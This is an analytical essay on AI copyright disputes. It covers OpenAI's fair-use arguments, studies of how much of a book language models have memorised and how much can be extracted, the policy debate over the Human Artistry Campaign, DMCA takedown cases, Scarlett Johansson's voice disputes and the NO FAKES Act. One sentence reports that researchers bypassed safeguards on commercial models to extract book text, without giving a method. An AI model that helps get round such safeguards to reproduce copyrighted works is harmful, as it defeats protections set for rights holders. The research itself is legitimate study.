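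OpenAI also argues that a lost licence fee cannot count as harm if the use is fair, because fair use needs no permission. Otherwise, every fair use would cause harm, since the user could always have paid for a licence. This reasoning is sound, but it helps OpenAI only if the use is fair on other grounds. Courts do sometimes count fees lost in a market that already exists or is likely to develop, and each new licensing deal makes it easier for copyright owners to show such a market. OpenAI expects the authors to cite its own licensing deals and told the court it would respond later.

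In its British submission, OpenAI also argued that requiring licences for training would most benefit the largest technology companies, which can afford the fees, hold huge stores of data, and already own copyrights from their moves into television and video games. OpenAI counted itself among the "medium-sized challenger companies" that would suffer. The concern is reasonable for a university or a start-up, but less so for OpenAI, which now says that over a billion people use its models. The company also opposed an opt-out rule, saying that owners object in so many different ways that developers struggle to tell which works are off limits. It wanted governments to regulate what models produce instead of what goes into them. In Washington, developers also argue that licensing would give China the lead in AI (see the section on Congress).

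### Artists on the other side

Some artists object to the campaign's language because they use generative AI themselves. In September 2023 a group of them wrote to Senator Chuck Schumer and the rest of Congress, with help from Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used set of free copyright licences. The letter, Creative Commons' *Artists Using Generative AI Demand Seat at Table from US Congress* (2023), had 191 names by the end of the month. The signatories wrote that AI tools open art to people without money, connections or "abled bodies", and complained that others dismissed their work as "stealing" and "data theft". Some artists feared a backlash if they used the tools at all. The signatories asked Congress to include them in its hearings on AI.

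The signatories include the artist Mario Klingemann and the music duo Dadabots, as well as Cristóbal Valenzuela and Anastasis Germanidis, who co-founded the AI video company Runway. Nearly 200 people signed, far fewer than the campaign's later totals, and the letter does not demand unlicensed training. The artists also shared one of the campaign's worries, that large corporations use technology to exploit artists' labour. The letter does show, however, that the campaign cannot speak for every artist. More recently, OpenAI reported that authors, journalists and other creators had filed briefs supporting fair use in the New York litigation.

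### How much of a book stays in the model

Much of the developers' case depends on the claim that a model learns from books without keeping them. In 2025 OpenAI told the British government that models "do not store training materials in a database". That is literally true, but whether someone can get a book back out of the model is a harder question. In its brief against the authors, OpenAI concedes that a model may memorise a passage that appears hundreds of times in its training data, such as the Gettysburg Address, but calls this "highly atypical".

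*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim on 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. For overlapping passages throughout each book, the study calculated the chance that a model, given 50 tokens of the text, would produce the next 50 exactly. It counted a passage as memorised if that chance was at least one in a thousand. This is stricter than it sounds, because a model that gave each correct token a 90% chance would get all 50 right only about once in 200 tries. As a check, the study ran the same test on books published after some of the models had finished training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing in those books came near the threshold.

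Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They measured how much of a book each model wrote out in long, nearly word-for-word stretches. The shares below therefore come from two different measures.

| Study | Model | Book | Share of the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | about 96% |
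| | Llama 3.1 70B | *The Alchemist* | about 49% |
| | Qwen 2.5 72B (Alibaba) | *The Alchemist* | about 6% |
| | DeepSeek V1 67B | *The Alchemist* | about 4% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | *Beloved* | about 12.5% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | under 0.4% |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 95.8% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | same | 76.8% |
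| | Grok 3 (xAI) | same | 70.3% |
| | GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | same | 4.0% |

*Harry Potter* is an extreme case. Most of the models in the first study had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, and even Llama 3.1 70B had usually memorised less than 2% of a book. In the second study, most experiments on eleven books still in copyright recovered 10% or less of the text. The researchers had to bypass safeguards to extract text from Claude and GPT-4.1, but they did not need to for Gemini and Grok. Newer models have replaced all four, and the researchers warn against using the figures to rank the companies.

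OpenAI prefers to measure copying by what ordinary users see. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for text from the authors' 212 books and found 14 cases of copying, all but two of them 32 words or shorter. The authors' side found 31 cases in 108 million conversations. At OpenAI's rate, a billion conversations would contain about 700 such passages, so readers are not using ChatGPT to get free novels. But OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and filters their output. The low rate may be a result of these measures, so it is weak evidence of how much text the model itself contains.

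In March 2026, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that models could reproduce as much as 85–90% of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, rejected that figure because it counted matches as short as five words, which can easily occur by chance. The usual minimum is about 37 words. Cooper accepted that the researchers had also recovered some genuine passages hundreds of words long, and made the criticism public because people considering lawsuits wanted to cite the 85–90% figure.

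The experiments refute the claim that models never keep the books they are trained on, and the opposite claim that a model is a compressed library of everything in its training data. Cooper and colleagues say that their results do not address whether training is fair use, but that a model that has memorised most of *Harry Potter* may itself count as a copy, and a company that lets the public download it may be distributing the book. The results also weaken the comparison with Google Books, where the court dismissed the risk that hackers would get at the scans. With some models, users can recover a book from the product, though the researchers doubt that many would bother when there are easier ways to pirate one. Because memorisation varies so much from book to book, they think it a poor basis for a class action on behalf of all authors.

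For judging training in general, the differences in how much models memorise matter more than the highest score. Llama 3.1 70B memorised about half of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size memorised about a twentieth. Developers can reduce memorisation, for instance by removing duplicate passages before training. A judge could therefore hold a company liable for a model that recites books without ruling against training in general. This helps developers as a group, but not a company whose model recites whole chapters, because that company can't easily claim that the copying was unavoidable.

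The campaign would object even to a model that memorised nothing. The models retained almost nothing of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in the authors' suit against Meta. He objects that Meta copied his books to build a product without asking him, and this objection would still apply if the model had memorised none of their text.

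## The policy analysts who reject the campaign's slogan, and the reply to them

On February 20, 2026, about a month after the launch, two policy analysts criticized the campaign in an essay on the website Tech Policy Press. Luke Hogg works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank that began in Silicon Valley, and Nick Garcia is a lawyer at Public Knowledge, a nonprofit that promotes free expression and an open internet. They accept that artists have good reason to worry about AI's effect on their livelihoods. But they object to the word "theft", which they think conflates several disputes, and they distrust the trade groups behind the campaign. Keith Kupferschmid, the chief executive of the Copyright Alliance, which had joined the campaign, replied in IPWatchdog on March 11.

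Much of both pieces is about the NO FAKES Act, a bill on digital imitations of people's voices and faces, which the next section covers. The rest is about AI training.

### Scraping, training and output

Hogg and Garcia mainly ask the campaign, "what, exactly, is the theft?" The wrong could be scraping the work from the internet, training a model on it, or producing output that copies it. They argue that lawmakers would need different rules for each, and a novelist who won her argument would get something different in each case.

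If the wrong is scraping, the dispute is about access. A court or legislator would ask whether the website's owner consented, whether the developer got around a paywall or other technical barrier, and what security the site should have had. Some of these disputes fall outside copyright, such as those over whether the developer broke a website's terms of use. The claim may also belong to the site's operator rather than the author. And the developer could avoid the problem by getting the text another way. If it bought a novel for $20 and scanned it, the novelist would earn her usual royalty and nothing more.

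If the wrong is training, buying a copy of the novel doesn't by itself make the training lawful. A judge still has to decide whether making a model is a transformative use of the novel and whether the model substitutes for the novel in the market. If the novelist wins, the developer needs her permission to train on the novel, and she can charge for it or refuse. The general duty to license that the campaign wants follows only if training is the wrong.

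If the wrong is in a model's output, a novelist has a claim only when the model reproduces protected parts of her book. Hogg and Garcia would then want to know how often that happens and which remedies would stop it without banning tools that have lawful uses. They also want to keep the old rules that leave genre, style and summaries free for everyone to use. Most novelists would probably get nothing under this approach, since models seem to retain very little of most books.

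Suing over output is also complicated because it can be unclear who made the copy when a user asks for a chapter and the model supplies it. In 2026 the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony* made it harder to hold a company responsible for helping someone else infringe. Copyhype (2026) quoted the lawyer Aaron Moss, who expects the fight over AI output to depend instead on direct liability, meaning whether the AI company itself did the copying.

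To show why the distinctions matter, Hogg and Garcia cite a ruling on Anthropic, covered in a later section. The judge found that training on books was fair use but still held the company accountable for getting millions of them from pirate sources. Hogg and Garcia's own list describes scraping as the collection of public data, but it leaves out downloading books from pirate libraries, which is the developers' conduct that comes closest to the ordinary meaning of theft.

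Kupferschmid replies that everyone understood the campaign perfectly well, and that it stands for the principle that developers should license the works they train on. Complete Music Update read it that way the day after the launch. This is a fair defence of the artists' short statement. It is a weaker defence of the coalition's press release, which moves within a few sentences from the taking of works to misinformation and deepfakes, because a training licence would do little about deepfakes.

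Still, an artist can hold more than one of the three views. She can believe both that a developer should ask before copying her work and that its product should not reproduce it. The distinctions determine what she can sue for and what legislation Congress would have to write. A newspaper ad can reasonably leave them out, but the omission is more serious when the organisers lobby.

### The dancing toddler and the deleted lecture

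Hogg and Garcia also argue from history that the recording and publishing industries have long asked for stronger enforcement in the name of artists, but that record labels, publishers and other media companies benefited first and people with the least power bore the burden. They cite as evidence two disputes over notice and takedown, the procedure Congress created in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998.

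The procedure protects a platform such as YouTube from liability for its users' uploads if it promptly removes material when a copyright owner complains. The owner must state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. If the user objects, the platform restores the material 10 to 14 business days later unless the owner sues. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents the facts in a notice can be liable for damages.

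In February 2007 Stephanie Lenz, a mother in Pennsylvania, posted a 29-second video of her two young children dancing in the kitchen to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". By June, 28 people had watched it, mostly friends and family, according to ABC News' *The Home Video Prince Doesn't Want You to See* (2007). An assistant in Universal's legal department, who checked YouTube every day for Prince songs, put the video on a list of more than 200 for removal. He was supposed to consider whether the song was recognisable and whether it was the focus of the video, but his guidelines did not mention fair use. Lenz had to object twice and get help from a lawyer working for free before YouTube restored the video, about six weeks after removing it.

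Lenz then sued Universal for misrepresentation. In *Lenz v. Universal Music*, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled that copyright owners must consider fair use before they send a notice. But it said that judges could not overrule an owner who sincerely believed the use was not fair, even if they disagreed. The parties settled in 2018. Lenz said that Universal's review process had become "much better", according to Courthouse News' *Fight Over Dancing Baby Video Ends in Settlement*.

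The case supports the essay less well than it first appears to. Hogg and Garcia write that Universal fought fiercely to have the clip removed, but the clip was already back online when Lenz sued, and the years of litigation were about whether Universal had broken the law by sending the notice. Prince was also on Universal's side. The company told ABC News that it acted for him and that he believed no such site should use his music without his consent, and a source involved in the dispute said that he searched for the videos himself. Lenz's case is therefore a poor example of a company enforcing copyright at an artist's expense, though it is a good example of a copyright owner overreaching against an ordinary person.

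The dispute over Lawrence Lessig's lecture fits the argument better. Lessig, a Harvard law professor and co-founder of Creative Commons, gave the lecture in South Korea in 2010 and illustrated it with clips of amateurs dancing to "Lisztomania" by the French band Phoenix. Liberation Music, an Australian label that represented the band in New Zealand, had YouTube take the lecture down and then threatened to sue. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, represented Lessig and reported that one employee without legal training had handled the matter and had threatened the lawsuit without watching the lecture. In a 2014 settlement, the label paid an undisclosed sum, agreed that Lessig's use was fair, and promised that a person would review every future takedown notice.

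Phoenix had not approved any of this, and the label was enforcing the musicians' rights against their wishes. Techdirt's *Band Whose Label Threatened Larry Lessig Comes Out Strongly* reports that the band posted the lecture on its own blog. Music Feeds' *Phoenix Back Copyright Reform After Aussie YouTube Takedown Dispute* quotes a statement in which the band also encouraged people to make and post their own versions of its songs.

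### Whether the examples are out of date

Kupferschmid dismisses the two cases as "very dated" and cherry-picked. He has a point, since both companies changed their procedures afterwards and two disputes can't establish how an industry behaves. But the legal weakness Lenz encountered still exists. In September 2026, EFF reported that it had lost a case for Channel 781, a group of volunteer journalists in Waltham, Massachusetts. The local public-access television station had sent takedown notices for 15 of the group's videos, which used excerpts from the station's recordings of city government meetings. YouTube disabled the whole channel days before a local election. The court accepted that the station sincerely believed the videos were infringing, and held that the law does not require even a reasonable analysis of fair use. EFF plans to appeal.

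That case is recent, but a community television station sent the notices, so it is weak evidence about record labels. Better evidence on who benefits comes from *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, a preliminary draft by Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026), who uploaded recordings and compositions to YouTube to see how its Content ID system responded. The system compares uploads with files that copyright owners supply, and lets those owners block a matching video or collect its advertising revenue. It flagged about 90% of works represented by major labels but only about 50% of the others. It also flagged nearly half of the uploads that it should have left alone.

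The result supports the claim that enforcement serves large companies best. Large labels use Content ID directly, while small ones often must go through a middleman who charges a fee, and some may decide it isn't worth the trouble. Content ID is YouTube's own system and goes beyond what the DMCA requires. But the smaller owners did worse in the test because the system protected their music less. Some of them may conclude that they need better access to enforcement, which is nearly the opposite of what Hogg and Garcia want them to conclude.

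Kupferschmid also argues that the history no longer matters because individual creators and creative companies "have never been more united". They do largely agree that AI companies should pay, but beyond that the claim was doubtful when he made it and looks worse now. Silicon Flatirons' *Copyright Conference Transcript* (2026) records a speaker in November 2025 observing that copyright litigation had exposed divisions between creative workers and "industrial rightsholders". Three months after Kupferschmid's reply, 31 music groups published their open letter against the labels' AI deals. Copyright Alliance's *Who We Represent* lists both Universal and one of those groups, the Music Artists Coalition, as members.

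### Who would gain if training required a licence

Hogg and Garcia predict that if Congress treats training as something like theft, the largest companies on both sides will win. Media conglomerates have big catalogues to sell, and big technology firms can afford to negotiate for them. Small publishers, independent labels, start-ups, researchers and working creators would be "pushed to the margins". The prediction is plausible, since the cost of negotiating favours companies with large catalogues.

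Kupferschmid replies that independent artists would be far worse off if training needed no licence, because they would have no control over the use of their work and "nothing to offer in a negotiation". For creators who own their copyrights, this is the best argument in his piece. Under a licensing rule, an illustrator with a few hundred pictures online might never hear from an AI company and so earn nothing, as the critics expect. But if training needs no licence, she also earns nothing, and she can't refuse. To persuade her, the critics would have to show that a licensing rule leaves her worse off than no rule, perhaps because it lets a few companies dominate the market in which she sells. They hint at this argument but don't develop it.

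Kupferschmid does not answer the part of the prediction about start-ups and researchers. Congress could exempt them from a licensing rule, but the Human Artistry Campaign opposes new exemptions in its principles.

He makes a stronger point when he says that licensing large numbers of independent works is not a new problem. He names no examples in the reply, but several of the Copyright Alliance's members already do this as a business. BMI licenses public performances of songs for songwriters and publishers, and the Copyright Clearance Center sells businesses permission to copy from many publishers at once. Merlin's deal with Udio also shows that independent labels can negotiate as a group.

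Kupferschmid defends a free market of "willing buyers and sellers", but some of the best existing licensing systems are not free markets. SoundExchange, another Alliance member, relies on a compulsory licence. According to his IPWatchdog biography, Kupferschmid contributed to the Music Modernization Act of 2018, which created a similar mandatory licence that lets streaming services use songs without asking each songwriter. Such systems reach small creators because nobody has to negotiate with them one by one. A purely voluntary system might reach them too, but it would have to persuade large numbers of people to join.

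Kupferschmid adds that none of this can "even get off the ground" for AI until developers stop insisting on free use. But when his own organisation, the Copyright Alliance, announced an AI campaign in 2025, it said that the market for AI training licences "continues to develop and expand", which is hard to reconcile with his claim. He may mean only collective schemes for individual creators, which would be easier to defend.

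### What the critics would do instead

Hogg and Garcia do offer some proposals, although Kupferschmid complains that the critics only raise questions and ask for more debate. They would enforce existing copyright law against infringing output, with quick dispute procedures that are harder to abuse than the DMCA's. On consent and pay, they want developers to be more open about their training data and would consider "all forms of compensation", as long as Congress does not turn the whole internet into a toll road. They also want narrow rules against the abuse of people's identities.

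But the essay's proposals on pay are very limited. They include no fund, tax or fee, and give companies no reason to pay voluntarily. Openness alone would help some creators, but if training is lawful, an illustrator who learns that a company used her pictures can do little except complain.

The critics also come closest to the campaign in calling for transparency, since the campaign's principles require developers to keep complete records. Others in the technology world reject even transparency. Brian Williamson, a London consultant whose clients have included technology companies, argues that disclosure could be impractical and could expose trade secrets. He points out in *Copyright AI Just Wants to Learn Fair Enough* that training collections are vast and that it is hard to tell which parts are under copyright.

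### The charge that both groups speak for "Big AI"

Kupferschmid opens his reply by calling the two critics' employers "tech-aligned proxies" through which "Big AI" answered the campaign. He gives no evidence about their funding, but both organisations publish some information about it, which partly supports his description.

The Foundation for American Innovation has the closer ties. Its *About* page lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon among its corporate supporters and event sponsors. It also lists a16z, the venture capital firm co-founded by Marc Andreessen, whom Kupferschmid compares to a Bond villain without mentioning the connection. *FAI's 2025 Growth and Program Breakdown* (2026) gives preliminary figures showing that the foundation's revenue rose from $5 million in 2024 to about $20 million in 2025. Industry and venture capital supplied 31% of the 2025 total,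 or roughly $6 million. Not all of that came from AI companies, since the supporters also include ExxonMobil and Southern Company. Charitable foundations and nonprofits gave 56% of the total. The organisation says that it generally takes no institutional positions and lets its staff disagree in public, so the essay is better read as Hogg's view than as the foundation's.

Public Knowledge received at least $100,000 each from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2024, according to its published donor list. Its *2023 Annual Giving From Major Supporters & Sponsors* (2025) lists Google, Meta and Microsoft at the same level for the previous year, but not OpenAI. The organisation gets most of its revenue from charitable foundations and caps each company's contribution at 10% of its budget. One Ford Foundation grant, *General support to promote freedom of expression*, is worth $900,000 over two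 years. Disney and the Writers Guild of America West, a screenwriters' union, gave smaller amounts in 2024, and Disney is also a member of the Copyright Alliance.

AI companies help fund both organisations, and the two analysts should have told their readers so. To call them proxies, Kupferschmid would need to show that the money determines what they write, and some evidence suggests it doesn't. Public Knowledge's then head, Gigi Sohn, criticised the Lenz takedown to ABC News in October 2007, eight years before OpenAI existed. In the essay, Hogg and Garcia also separate the question of how a company got a book from what it did with it, while OpenAI has since urged a court not to separate them. However, their warning that licensing would drive out smaller developers closely resembles what OpenAI told the British government in 2025.

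The same test would discredit Kupferschmid of the Copyright Alliance, whose members include Disney, News Corp and the RIAA. Its members also include Adobe and Oracle, which sell AI products. Each side's funding is a good reason to check its claims carefully, but it doesn't show whether a licensing rule would help an illustrator.

### Critics who dislike both licensing and AI companies

Some people who doubt the licensing remedy have no sympathy for the developers. In *The AI-Copyright Trap*, Carys Craig, a Canadian law professor, argues that copyright is the wrong tool for protecting creators from AI. She calls the belief that it is the best tool a trap, because stronger copyright may satisfy a few powerful companies while harming the more vulnerable people drawn to it. She also thinks the trap would be practically impossible to escape. If she's right, it would be a mistake to adopt a licensing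 rule now and plan to repair its effects on small creators later.

The commentator at AppleInsider calls AI an efficient plagiarism machine and complains that AI companies take the site's articles, but doubts that licensing would help artists much. The commentator asks what would stop publishers from putting AI training rights into their standard contracts, leaving new authors to accept the clause or find another publisher. This is a problem for Kupferschmid's argument that creators need a legal right in order to bargain, because an author could sign that right over to her publisher before any AI company makes an offer.

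## Scarlett Johansson's disputes over her voice and likeness, and the NO FAKES Act

Hogg, Garcia and Kupferschmid spend much of their exchange on the NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress about digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made imitations of a real person's voice or appearance. Scarlett Johansson, the campaign's best-known signatory, has been fighting AI companies over this kind of imitation, which is a different problem from training on someone's work without a licence. Between 2023 and 2025 she publicly objected to an advertisement, a chatbot's voice and a viral video, but she did not complain in any of those disputes that anyone had trained a model on her films.

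### An app, a chatbot and a viral video

In autumn 2023, an ad on X for an image app called Lisa AI: 90s Yearbook & Avatar used real footage of Johansson and AI-generated pictures. *Scarlett Johansson hits AI app with legal action for cloning her voice* (Roth, 2023) reported that the ad also used an AI-generated version of her voice. Johansson had not agreed to any of this. According to The Decoder's *Scarlett Johansson battles AI app for using her likeness without permission*, her lawyer, Kevin Yorn, told *Variety* that she was not a spokesperson for the app and that he had taken legal action. The ad disappeared, and no court ruling or settlement has become public.

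Her dispute with OpenAI began at about the same time but stayed private until the following May. According to Fortune (2024), Johansson said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked her in September 2023 to voice ChatGPT. She had played an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*. A separate Fortune article reported her saying that Altman told her people would find her voice "comforting". She declined the offer. The same month, OpenAI gave ChatGPT five voices, including one named Sky.

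On May 13, 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a new model that could hold a spoken conversation. It used the Sky voice, and many viewers thought they were hearing Johansson. Altman posted a single word, "her". According to Johansson, he had contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration to ask her to reconsider, and OpenAI held it before they could talk. Her lawyers wrote to the company asking how it had made the voice. On May 20 OpenAI said it would pause Sky, and hours later Johansson published her account and threatened legal action, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported. There is no public sign that she sued.

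In February 2025, an AI-generated video spread online that showed Johansson, Jerry Seinfeld and other Jewish celebrities in T-shirts with an obscene message for the rapper Kanye West, who had been posting antisemitic remarks. None of them had taken part. Johansson told *People* magazine that she had no tolerance for antisemitism but saw hate speech multiplied by AI as a greater threat than any one person. She asked the government to make AI legislation "a top priority", according to Roth, in *Scarlett Johansson calls for deepfake ban after AI video goes viral*. She had already called for a law during the Sky dispute. Her main public step since then has been signing the campaign's statement.

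### What is known about Sky

OpenAI has always denied that Sky was an imitation. It said the voice belonged to "a different professional actress using her own natural speaking voice", in a blog post quoted in The Nightly's *Scarlett Johansson hires lawyers and demands removal of voice for OpenAI’s chatbot*. Altman told Fortune that the company had cast her before contacting Johansson, and apologised for not communicating better. OpenAI would not name the actress, citing her privacy, according to Movieguide's *Scarlett Johansson Claims OpenAI Copied Her Voice Without Consent*.

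Independent reporting supports much of OpenAI's account. Two days after OpenAI paused Sky, the Washington Post reported from documents, recordings and interviews that the company had hired the actress who voiced Sky months before Altman first approached Johansson. The actress's agent said that nobody at OpenAI had mentioned Johansson or *Her* to the actress. The Post also listened to the actress's original voice test and found that her natural voice sounded identical to Sky.

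Still, Sky did sound like Johansson. The American broadcaster NPR asked a speech laboratory at Arizona State University to compare Sky with the voices of about 600 actresses. Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of the others, but the software often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's as closer than hers.

There is therefore good evidence that OpenAI wanted Johansson's voice, failed to get it, and used another woman's. Nobody has produced evidence that it built Sky from recordings of Johansson, though headlines about a "copied" voice may have left that impression. It is unclear why OpenAI chose this actress and used her voice for the demonstration. It may have wanted a voice like the one in *Her* before it called Johansson. Only OpenAI's internal records could settle that, and no judge has ordered the company to produce them because there has been no lawsuit.

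### A voice is not a work

Copyright would not have helped Johansson much in any of these disputes, because it doesn't cover a voice itself. The owner of a recording can stop others from copying its sounds, but the Copyright Act expressly lets anyone make a new recording that imitates them. If the makers of the Lisa AI ad cloned her voice from film clips, they may well have infringed a copyright, but a studio would normally have owned it. And a company that hires an actor with a similar voice doesn't have to copy any work.

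If a developer trained a video model on all of Johansson's films, and the model never produced anyone who looked or sounded like her, the studios might have a copyright claim, but nobody would have imitated her. The campaign's demand for training licences and her demand for control over her voice therefore need different laws.

People in her position rely mainly on state right-of-publicity laws, which vary. Purvi Patel Albers, a partner at the law firm Haynes Boone, says a company generally violates these laws by using someone's name, image or likeness, including their voice, without permission to promote a business or product.

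The leading case on imitated voices, *Midler v. Ford*, began with a similar refusal. In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance", which she had recorded in the 1970s, for a Ford commercial. Her manager said no. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backing vocals for Midler for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. People who heard the commercial told Midler they had thought she was singing.

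The agency had a licence for the song, so Midler had no copyright claim. California's publicity statute didn't help her because it covered only a person's actual voice. But in 1988 the Ninth Circuit allowed her to sue under California's judge-made common law. It held that a company commits a wrong if it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury awarded Midler $400,000 from the agency. Tom Waits later won a larger sum from the snack company Frito-Lay over a radio ad in which another singer imitated his growl.

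eWeek's *Scarlett Johansson Joins Hollywood Stars in Blasting AI Giants for 'Theft'* cites both cases as precedents and reports that legal experts thought Johansson had "a pretty strong case". She would have met most of the test easily. Her voice is famous, and OpenAI sells subscriptions to ChatGPT. A court would have had to extend the ruling from singing to speech, but that seems a small step.

It is unclear whether OpenAI deliberately imitated Johansson. In Midler's case, Young & Rubicam asked Midler first and then told her replacement to copy her. OpenAI apparently hired its actress before approaching Johansson, and the actress spoke in her own voice, so Johansson's case looks weaker. Albers considered OpenAI's approach to Johansson vital evidence and thought the company was clearly after her voice. Altman's second request and his "her" post do suggest that by May 2024 he at least knew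 about the resemblance and welcomed it. The Verge's *Lawyers say OpenAI could be in real trouble with Scarlett Johansson* (2024) reported that the company could face legal consequences even if it had not intended the likeness. Liability without intent would go beyond the rule in Midler's case. It would also be hard on the other actress, who would be unable to sell her own voice because a more famous woman has a similar one.

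### Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the voice actors' lawsuit

Several states have updated their laws for AI. Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act took effect in July 2024. It added voices, including simulated ones, to the names, photographs and likenesses the state already protected, so a Tennessee singer no longer needs a ruling like Midler's. The law also makes companies liable for distributing software whose main purpose is to imitate a particular person without permission, and it lets a record label sue on behalf of an artist under exclusive contract. California and Illinois have passed laws on digital replicas too, but in many states people still have to rely on older rules that judges and legislators wrote with advertising in mind.

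A lawsuit against the AI voice company LOVO shows how much these state laws matter to people who are not famous. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, had sold recordings through the freelance website Fiverr for $1,200 and $400. They sued in May 2024, alleging that LOVO had used the recordings to make and sell clones of their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York ruled that copyright did not cover clones that merely imitated their voices. But he allowed their claims under New York's consumer protection law and its century-old law on the commercial use of a person's identity to proceed.

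### The right the NO FAKES Act would create

The NO FAKES Act would give everyone in the country a federal right to decide who may use a digital replica of them. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* lists a discussion draft in 2023 and bills in 2024 and 2025 before the current one, which senators and representatives introduced on May 20, 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee then amended the Senate bill, and the details below come from the amended text, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026).

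The bill defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as a particular person. It must show the person in a performance they never gave, or materially change the fundamental character of one they did give. Anyone who knowingly made such a replica available to the public without permission would be liable, even with a disclaimer that AI made it. An individual would owe at least $5,000 in damages per work, and a company at least $25,000.

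Companies that supply imitation tools would also be liable, but only if the tool is designed or marketed mainly to replicate specific people without permission, or has little other commercial use. A general-purpose model that can produce replicas would be exempt from this rule, and training a model on someone's work would not violate the bill.

The right is a form of property, but a living person can't sell it outright or lose it in a bankruptcy. An adult can license it for up to 10 years at a time, in a written agreement that she signs and that gives a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. The version introduced in May also let an authorised representative sign for an adult, but the committee removed that option. A licence of a child's right needs a court's approval, lasts no more than five years and ends when the child turns 18. These limits don't apply to licences under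 a union agreement that addresses digital replicas.

The 10-year limit on licences does not stop a company from using a replica after the licence expires, as long as the company made the replica under that licence and keeps to the original terms. An actor who signs a badly drafted contract at 25 could therefore find her replica still in use when she is 50.

After a person's death the right passes to her heirs for 10 years. They can renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they file a notice and can show recent authorised public use of her voice or likeness. The committee made renewal much easier by counting a film or recording as use as long as it is still commercially available. The estate of almost any major film star could then keep the right for the full 70 years. The bill also covers people who are already dead, so Elvis Presley's estate could register and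 control digital replicas of him until 2047.

The main exceptions in the NO FAKES Act are for news, documentaries and biographies, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, and fleeting uses. Biographical works lose their exception if they create the false impression that the person took part. None of the exceptions covers sexually explicit material.

If the bill had been law, Johansson would have had a very strong claim over the Lisa AI ad. Her claim over the Kanye West video, which prompted her most direct call for legislation, would have been less certain. The video was political commentary, so its makers could have invoked an exception. Johansson could have answered that they had attributed a message to her, but many satirists also do this to the people they portray.

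A claim over Sky would be harder still to decide. The committee added a defence for "purely coincidental" resemblance, but it does not apply if the person is well known and her voice has commercial value, so OpenAI could not have used it against Johansson even if the likeness was accidental. OpenAI could still have argued that Sky was an authorised replica of the actress it hired, or that it did not know of any unauthorised replica. Under the bill, judges would have to decide how to treat cases where two people sound alike and only one of them is famous.

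### Takedowns under the bill

Like the DMCA, the bill would protect a platform from liability if it promptly removes material after a complaint. But the two procedures differ in ways that affect people whose videos are removed by mistake.

| | DMCA | NO FAKES Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can complain | The copyright owner or an agent | The person imitated, her heirs or licensees, an agent, or a recording artist's label |
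| Repeat uploads | No general duty to block them | Sites for user uploads must remove later copies that match a digital fingerprint |
| How the uploader objects | A signed statement; an electronic signature is enough | A statement signed by hand in front of a notary |
| After the objection | The platform restores the material in 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues | The platform may restore it after at least 14 days unless the complainant sues |
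| False complaints | Damages for knowing misrepresentation | At least $25,000 per notice; failure to consider the exceptions in good faith counts as knowing misrepresentation |

The penalty for false complaints is an improvement. A company that sent notices without considering the exceptions, as Universal did with fair use in the Lenz case, would owe at least $25,000 for each notice. But a complainant can sign electronically, while the uploader has to find a notary, swear to the facts under penalty of perjury and agree to let a federal court hear any lawsuit. Many people would probably let a home video stay down rather than do all that.

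The financial incentives also favour removal. A platform that has not made a good-faith effort to follow the procedure would owe $5,000 for each display or copy of a replica, up to $750,000 per work, a maximum it would reach after 150 displays. The bill doesn't require a platform to restore anything it removes. The committee's text contains one safeguard, which limits a platform's liability to actual damages if it leaves up a video it reasonably believes is genuine. The safeguard does not apply to a platform that reasonably believes a replica is a parody.

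### The supporters

Hogg and Garcia say the Human Artistry Campaign has lobbied mostly for the NO FAKES Act. One of its members, the Recording Academy (2026), has made the bill a top priority for two years running and this year took Grammy winners and nominees to meet 40 members of Congress. SAG-AFTRA also supports it. The RIAA, the record companies' association, claims in *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act as Broad Consensus Pushes Landmark* (2026) that the White House's proposed framework for national AI legislation backs the bill too.

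The labels had their own reasons to want a law after April 2023, when an anonymous producer released a song that imitated the voices of Drake and The Weeknd. Universal, which releases both artists' music, could use copyright to object to a sample in the track, but not to the imitated voices. The NO FAKES Act would cover such imitations and let a label send a complaint or sue on its own. As the Phoenix episode showed, a label may enforce rights that its artists would not. An artist could prevent this by authorising the replica, but only if she knew about it first.

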